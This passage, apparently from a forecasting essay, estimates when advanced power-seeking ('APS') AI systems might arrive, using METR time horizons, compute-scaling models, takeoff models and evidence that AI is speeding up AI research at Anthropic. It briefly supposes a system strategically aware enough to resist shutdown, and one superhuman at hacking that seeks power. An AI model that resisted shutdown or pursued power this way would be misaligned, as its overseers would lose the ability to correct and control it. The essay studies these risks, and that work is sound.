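*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip.

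The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The 2025 team collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total, and had to estimate the times for 21 tasks.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the pass mark represents human performance.
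3. METR fits a logistic curve, which relates a model's probability of success, p, to the human time, t. The formula can be written p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours. It succeeds on just over a third of 24-hour tasks and about 9% of 167-hour tasks (roughly a month of full-time work).

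A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. The model usually spends less time on them, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

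### Faster doubling

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Over the whole period, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Extending the trend, they projected that models would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, although o3 was already above the trend line.

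METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates in January 2026. It uses 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14. On this suite, horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one, and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the change came from the choice of tasks. For the same models, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper.

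METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite.

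It is unclear how long the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, attributes it to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes a sizable share of compute. Ord's estimates also suggested a slowdown, but the November figure does not show one yet. The gains may also be narrow, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically.

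### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra set the median forecast higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

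In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't treat the 12-hour estimate as precise, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks were more persuasive, because Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours.

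Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Such progress might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of two to four hours, depending on the version of the suite.

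### Extrapolating to a month

Going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 167 hours takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings. That would take about 14 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 27 months at seven months per doubling. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's interval and for an 80% success rate, assuming that the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
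|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 3.8 | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 5.3 hours (low end) | 5.0 | summer 2027 | early 2029 |
| 66 hours (high end) | 1.3 | summer 2026 | late 2026 |
| 2.4 hours (80% success) | 6.1 | end of 2027 | autumn 2029 |

Assuming no better algorithms, the compute estimate gave similar years for the example's two smaller requirements, mid-2027 and the end of 2028. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two methods are not independent, because the length of tasks models can complete has grown as developers used more compute. The agreement also supports a date for APS systems only if building one is about as hard as building a model that completes month-long software tasks.

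There is no good reason to pick a month, or any other length, as the threshold. An APS system has to outperform the best humans, but METR compares models with professionals who have about five years' experience on average and are new to the project. A 50% horizon also allows the model to fail half the time. The tasks don't test strategic awareness, so a model could complete month-long programming projects without representing what would happen if it resisted shutdown. A model with a much shorter horizon could qualify as an APS system if it were superhuman at hacking and understood its situation.

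Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. So a model with a one-month horizon in software could have a horizon of hours or minutes in persuasion or business strategy.

Cotra suspects the measure may break down at around this length. Debugging one failing test is hard to share between people because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and one that takes several years of work almost always consists of smaller milestones. METR already counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If most long projects can be split like this, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and the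 rest doing the pieces.

Cotra thinks dividing a long project into pieces probably won't fully work, because people do better work when they understand the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But AI agents are cheap to run and can do tedious work for long periods, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. Some tasks that look like months of work would then count as much shorter.

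### If compute growth slows

The extrapolation assumes a constant doubling time, but spending on compute may not keep growing at its recent rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the two in three steps:

1. The horizon depends on effective compute, so more training compute and better algorithms both raise it.
2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic efficiency also depends on compute. Ideas may get harder to find as the field advances.
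3. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, both sources of progress speed up or slow down with the total.

The result is

growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of research compute,

where c = γ(1 + r). Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The factor r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of experimental compute. If growth in compute falls by half, measured on a logarithmic scale, growth in the horizon falls by half too, and the doubling time becomes twice as long.

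To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in a family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. A single slope for all the models explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how far each model's training departed from the compute-optimal split. The test covers about four orders of magnitude but only two families, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

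They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown.

These dates now look late because they start from 2025 horizons and assume the seven-month trend. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6 onward, a model would reach the 50% milestone in spring 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. But if compute growth had fallen from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year in February 2026, the formula would give a doubling time of 6.3 months instead of 3.6, or 12.3 months instead of seven. A model would then reach the 50% milestone in early 2028 on the faster trend, or around the end of 2029 on the slower one.

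The faster doubling is also a problem for the model. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 almost doubles the horizon's growth rate, yet Epoch AI's figures show training compute growing about fivefold a year throughout. Either c has changed or something else contributed, such as moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If that was a one-time gain, the model could still be right about the long run. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out AI systems speeding up progress by replacing researchers.

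### How reliable the horizons are

METR's estimates are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the extrapolation. People had completed timed runs of only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite, and METR estimated the times for the other 26. Opus 4.5's horizon on that suite was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. The longer tasks in the November update raise this limit, but their human times are also estimates.

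Errors in the human task times affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth rate. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

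A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon by four months at the fast rate or eight at the slow one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the times for those tasks too short compared with the rest and might change the slope.

The estimate depends even more on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor a month might therefore take an experienced maintainer one to four days. To do what a maintainer does in a month, a model would need a horizon 5 to 18 times as long, which adds 8 to 15 months to the extrapolation at the fast rate and 16 to 29 months at the slow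 one.

Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. GPT-4 was near the short end of the flat range in 2023, so some of the rapid growth in time horizons since then probably reflects models crossing that range.

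But that can't explain all of the growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, was already past the flat stretch, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling about every 3.7 months, almost the same rate as in the November update.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that we can't tell whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, like a degree of temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has such units. A forecaster can still use the trend to predict when models will complete longer tasks of the same kind. The objection is a bigger problem for inferring from a straight line on METR's chart that general ability is growing at a steady rate, or that it will reach some human level on schedule.

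### Judgement and slow feedback

METR chose tasks that a program can score, but most jobs include a lot of work that is harder to judge. The 2025 study rated its longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the model acts. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks and the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau. METR later found that agents also score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

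For the November update, METR included tasks that need something closer to the judgement research requires. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Neither task gives the quick, clear feedback that programming does.

Models are getting better at this kind of work too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two ratings are too few to extrapolate from, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

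This gap matters more for some of an APS system's abilities than for others. Hacking usually gives quick feedback because an attacker can see whether an attempt worked, while strategy in business or politics rarely does. A forecaster who expects the first APS systems to be superhuman hackers or engineers can therefore put more weight on METR's trend than one who expects superhuman strategists.

### Tasks inside OpenAI

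Developers can also record how often agents succeed at the jobs employees give them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Two months later, OpenAI published more modest figures in a follow-up with the same main title. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that serves models to users. The two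 announcements are compatible, because a system can do some tasks that take days and still fail at about half of those that take three hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Because METR hasn't measured every model, Naam estimates their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models are 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times longer than on Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam's method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure. That ratio implies a horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks.

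Naam lists three replies from critics: the index may be a poor basis for the conversion, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data, and some internal tasks may be impossible. The conversion does look generous, since extending Opus 4.6's estimated 80% horizon at the 3.6-month rate gives about 9 hours by September, a third of Naam's figure. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is far ahead, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

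Impossible tasks could badly distort the comparison. METR removes tasks with errors or confusing instructions from its suite, but a busy researcher may describe a job too vaguely or ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible at every length, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

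The gap is smaller at 50% success, where a few impossible tasks make less difference. A logistic curve through the internal results, 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, crosses 50% at roughly two hours. Multiplying the 12 minutes by Naam's ratio of 33 gives a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80%, and so about 33 hours at 50% if the usual factor of five holds. On these rough numbers, the benchmark horizon is still about 15 times the internal one. Some of this gap is to be expected from METR's own warnings, since OpenAI's researchers know their projects far better than METR's contractors know theirs.

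A gap of constant size would delay the forecast dates without changing the trend. A 15-fold gap is 3.9 doublings, which would move a one-month horizon on real work at 50% success to mid-2028 at the fast rate or summer 2030 at the slow rate. At 80% success, a 33-fold gap would move these dates to mid-2029 and summer 2032, respectively.

Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If the slower growth continues, even the later dates are too early. But OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. If success falls with task length about as steeply as on METR's tasks, that increase implies the horizon doubled roughly every four months, close to METR's rate. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the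 agents improved, and less than a year of data is too little to tell whether the horizon on messy work will grow as fast as on the benchmarks.

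## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

The dates for the example assume that algorithms keep improving threefold a year. But AI systems now do part of the research behind that improvement, so its pace may depend on how capable those systems are. Better AI adds research labour, which, together with compute for experiments, lets a developer find better algorithms sooner. Those algorithms raise the effective compute of the next training run, which produces better AI that adds still more research labour.

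Even if AI speeds up AI research, progress won't necessarily keep accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments may have to wait for chips no matter how many researchers want to run them. Forecasters have built several models to weigh these effects against each other.

### The Full Takeoff Model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) extends Cotra's biological anchors to include the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Its target is AGI, meaning AI that could readily do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. An APS system need not be this capable.

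The model starts from two estimates of training compute, both assuming 2020 algorithms. Davidson's central guess is that 10^36 FLOP would be enough to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and 10^32 FLOP would be enough for 20% of them, weighted by economic value. The "effective FLOP gap" between the two is four orders of magnitude, though Davidson thought one to eight was plausible.

The main equation is

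effective compute of the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

At each time step, the model calculates this product and looks up the share of tasks that AI can do. It then calculates how much AI labour speeds up improvements in software, hardware and the economy before the next step. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and five doublings of hardware efficiency, though the software figure relies on a shaky estimate of past spending.

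If AI does half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work done. Because AI copies cost little to run, the automated half can also get far more labour than before. This could multiply the total by up to four again, before the human tasks limit any further gains. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies research work by between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3. Automating 20% gives a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% gives a factor of 4 to 64.

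With Davidson's best guesses, going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100% takes about 12 years without automation and about five with it. The median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gives for the same compute requirement, though higher spending accounts for part of the difference. Crox's 2025 update moved the date to 2030. Davidson warns that the framework can't directly predict when AI will have situational awareness or superhuman persuasion, so it leaves out much of what separates an APS system from other capable AI.

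### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) starts from the same kind of compute requirement and puts it inside a model of the whole economy. Automation raises output, and an idealised planner decides how much of the output to spend on chips, research and other investment. The equation for software is

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × (research investment)^λ ÷ (current efficiency)^φ.

The exponent λ sets how much extra investment helps. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as efficiency rises. A software improvement makes every existing chip more useful, while a hardware improvement applies only to new ones.

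GATE also converts extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. In one illustration, using a hundred times more inference compute is equivalent to using ten times more training compute. At that rate, the example's model, with a training run of 1.2×10^28 FLOP, would perform as well as one trained with 1.2×10^29 FLOP on tasks where the developer is willing to pay for the extra inference.

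Between the start of the gap and full automation, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Leaving out the small share already automated at the start,

share of tasks = 1 − log₁₀(T/C)/gap,

where T is the compute needed for full automation and C is the effective compute of the largest run. Suppose C is 5×10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and the gap is four OOMs. If the example's 1.2×10^28 FLOP were enough for full automation, AI could already do about 90% of the economy's tasks. With 1.2×10^29 the share would be 65%, and with 1.2×10^31 about 15%. AI plainly can't do 90% yet. Even with a gap of one OOM, the bottom of Davidson's range, the smallest total would imply more than 60%. The two smaller totals could still be enough for an APS system, which has to excel at only some tasks, but the smallest is hard to defend as a requirement for AGI.

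With the median settings of Epoch AI's GATE model, AGI arrives in 2034, though Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions. Under the default settings, the world immediately spends 20% of its output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on AI development, partly because the model assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a model that starts from milestones in AI research. One is an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire programming staff. Another is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace the human researchers too. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

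The forecaster guesses how long a METR time horizon an Automated Coder needs and extends the measured trend to estimate the effective compute required. From there, the model's main relationship is roughly

software progress = (coding labour combined with experiment compute) × research taste, with diminishing returns.

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at coding and research taste, which speeds up the next round of software progress. Coding matters less after the first milestone, because a developer with unlimited programmers still has a limited supply of chips. Progress then depends mostly on how much the developer learns from each experiment.

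With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, the model gave 2029 for an Automated Coder and 2030 for a SAR. He then added a year to each for factors the model leaves out. By August 2026, his model-based forecast gave an even chance of a SAR before 2029.

A SAR is closer to an APS system than AGI is. It would outperform the best humans at work that brings power, have to plan long projects, and probably understand AI development well enough to have strategic awareness. The date a SAR arrives is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for APS systems, since an AI that was superhuman only at hacking might qualify sooner.

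### Inside Anthropic

Outsiders had little direct evidence of how much AI speeds up research at a leading developer until METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. For the assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

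The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

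METR guesses that AI is causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, though factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80%, along with most of the other key evidence, saying this information could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers at both organisations are significantly uncertain about it.

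Anthropic's own estimates were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the same document put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

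### How the forecast moved to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI now speeds up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This roughly matches a simple calculation: if the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raises it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old pace. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model-based forecast.

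They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
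| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues now all think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

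The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on overlapping data from one company. The February date deserves the least weight. A model that gave an observation less than a 4% chance may have the wrong structure, and keeping only the simulations that match the observation doesn't fix the structure but mostly selects simulations with extreme settings. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, already pushes the date later. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

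### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

AI could automate its own research soon without progress then exploding. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the question of when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even if the supply of compute stays fixed. Davidson updated strongly towards earlier automation and moderately towards such an explosion.

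The second update has three parts:

- Better models supplied much more research labour than Davidson had expected from about two years' worth of benchmark progress. This was the largest change.
- More labour raised total research effort although compute growth had not sped up. Davidson made only a minor update here, because compute could still become a bottleneck later.
- More effort may have produced more progress than expected. If AI was not behind the acceleration, this part must be stronger, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up.

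Davidson's 2023 estimate of 1.25 software doublings per doubling of cumulative research illustrates the condition for an explosion. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the AI labour available. If research effort rises in proportion to labour, each doubling comes faster than the last, because 1.25 is greater than one. If effort rises only as the square root of labour, because experiment compute is fixed, the figure falls to 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, and doublings get slower. To make up for this, labour would have to roughly triple with each doubling of software efficiency, which is possible if better algorithms make the AI researchers more skilled as well as more numerous.

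The first question matters more for estimating when an APS system will arrive, because a SAR may already qualify as one, whether or not an explosion follows. In the first version of the post, Davidson expected full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion.

### Experiments and scale

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument goes in three steps:

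1. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Algorithmic progress therefore has to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, research effort grows as the square root of labour, so researchers need 4 to 9 times as much labour.
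3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the figure may be about 10.

Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would not achieve as much, because people working in parallel get in each other's way.

Step 2 is the weakest because it assumes that labour can always make up for scarce compute. Under Cotra's square-root rule, ten times more labour raises research effort 3.2-fold, and effort has no upper limit. Davidson guesses that different economic tasks substitute poorly for each other. If labour and compute substitute equally poorly, ten times more labour raises effort only 2.3-fold, tripling effort takes about 42 times more labour, and no amount of labour can quadruple it. If experiments strictly limit research, extra labour doesn't raise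 effort at all.

METR's findings are evidence against the strict limit if AI really caused the acceleration. They are much less informative about a cap at several times the normal pace, which Davidson considers more plausible, because Anthropic may not have come close to that cap yet. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months but is not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

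Progress would also be limited if the best new algorithms help only in very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress came from a few inventions that save more compute at larger scale. AI researchers couldn't find many such inventions through small experiments, and a developer couldn't benefit from them without larger runs. This may hardly matter while training compute grows fivefold a year, but it would matter a great deal for an intelligence explosion that has to run on a fixed supply of chips, or for progress after investment levels off.

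### Whether the speed-up is real

The 1.9 figure depends heavily on which models are compared. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 could still be right. At 1.4, with 80% still due to AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be only 1.3.

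Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased internal models make that explanation hard to defend. But all these scores come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended work could have sped up less.

There were also reasons other than automated research to expect fast progress that year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* anticipated a large increase in training compute and better software for running agents on big jobs. METR is satisfied that it has ruled out the first explanation, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

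Employees' reports are even weaker evidence. Anthropic staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, close to Cotra's 10. But METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging such things accurately. The match with Cotra's figure is therefore only mildly reassuring, especially as Cotra's calculation could easily give 5 or 20.

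Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer the speed-up from the amount of code Anthropic produces, a method some colleagues dispute. One commenter pointed out that if researchers spent half their time on other work, and that work were a strict limit, faster coding could at most double code output. A much larger rise would suggest that the limit is not strict, unless much of the new code is of little use. Another commenter described a similar pattern, in which their team can now test many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

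### An error in the AI 2027 model

An earlier forecast from the same group shows how much depends on the size of the speed-up. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", as background for the AI 2027 scenario. One of its methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, starting from 15 minutes at 80% reliability. It assumed that the horizon would double every 4.5 months at first and that AI research would speed up along the way. The median estimate was 2027.

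A physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique that June, arguing that the model lacked a strong theoretical basis and fit past data poorly. Part of the poor fit came from a programming error. In one example, AI should have sped up research 1.87-fold at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing this error alone moved the median forecast about nine months later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, all the corrections together, including some from another critic, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

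titotal also objected to the weight on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The series adds up to a finite total: if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 45. From March 2025, the model would then reach any horizon at all by the end of 2028, even with no help from AI researchers. Under ordinary exponential growth, reaching a horizon of ten working years would take until 2031.

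The reply defends the assumption and says it deserved more weight. By METR's definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend can't reach in finite time. This is a good argument that growth must become faster than exponential if AI ever surpasses people at everything. It doesn't show that this change will start soon, and the forecast depends on when it starts.

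In the debate over whether to publish such models, titotal advised readers to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty instead of relying on a shaky forecast. The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid acting on some view of timelines, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Both positions seem reasonable, but the episode is a reason to distrust forecasts of a precise year. One mistaken formula for the speed-up moved the median by nine months, and the AI Futures Project has now moved its forecast again because of a new estimate of the speed-up.

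### What the speed-up does to the example

If AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7 from the end of 2026, algorithmic efficiency would improve 3^1.7, or about 6.5-fold, a year instead of threefold. With training compute still growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 32-fold a year instead of 15-fold.

This is less than METR's findings imply, because the 1.7 in the AI Futures Project's estimate is for overall progress. If all of that acceleration has to come from algorithms, they must improve 2.7 times as fast as before. The last column of the table uses a fourfold speed-up, which would be the maximum if labour substitutes poorly for experiment compute.

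| Training compute (FLOP, 2026 methods) | Date without a speed-up | Algorithms 1.7 times as fast | Algorithms 2.7 times as fast | Algorithms 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10^28 | spring 2027 | 1 month earlier | 2 months earlier | 2 months earlier |
| 1.2×10^29 | early 2028 | 3 months earlier | 6 months earlier | 8 months earlier |
| 1.2×10^31 | late 2029 | 8 months earlier | 14 months earlier | 19 months earlier |

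The speed-up barely matters for the smallest total, because developers have almost reached it already and the training run takes months. Research gains also have more time to compound when compute grows slowly. If training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, a 1.7-fold speed-up in algorithms brings the three totals forward by 1, 5 and 13 months, and the largest comes within reach in autumn 2029 instead of late 2030.

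All these figures assume a constant speed-up. Even a constant speed-up takes more and more AI labour as ideas get harder to find. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the speed-up keeps growing. If the compute requirement is thousands of times larger than today's biggest training run, switching between these two assumptions can move the date by more than a year.

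## Why near-term and later forecasts differ

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large panel had forecast artificial general intelligence for 2050. These dates are more than twenty years apart partly because they are for different systems. To compare forecasts, it helps to match their targets first, then look at their methods, and then at the assumptions still in dispute.

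### Whether present systems already qualify

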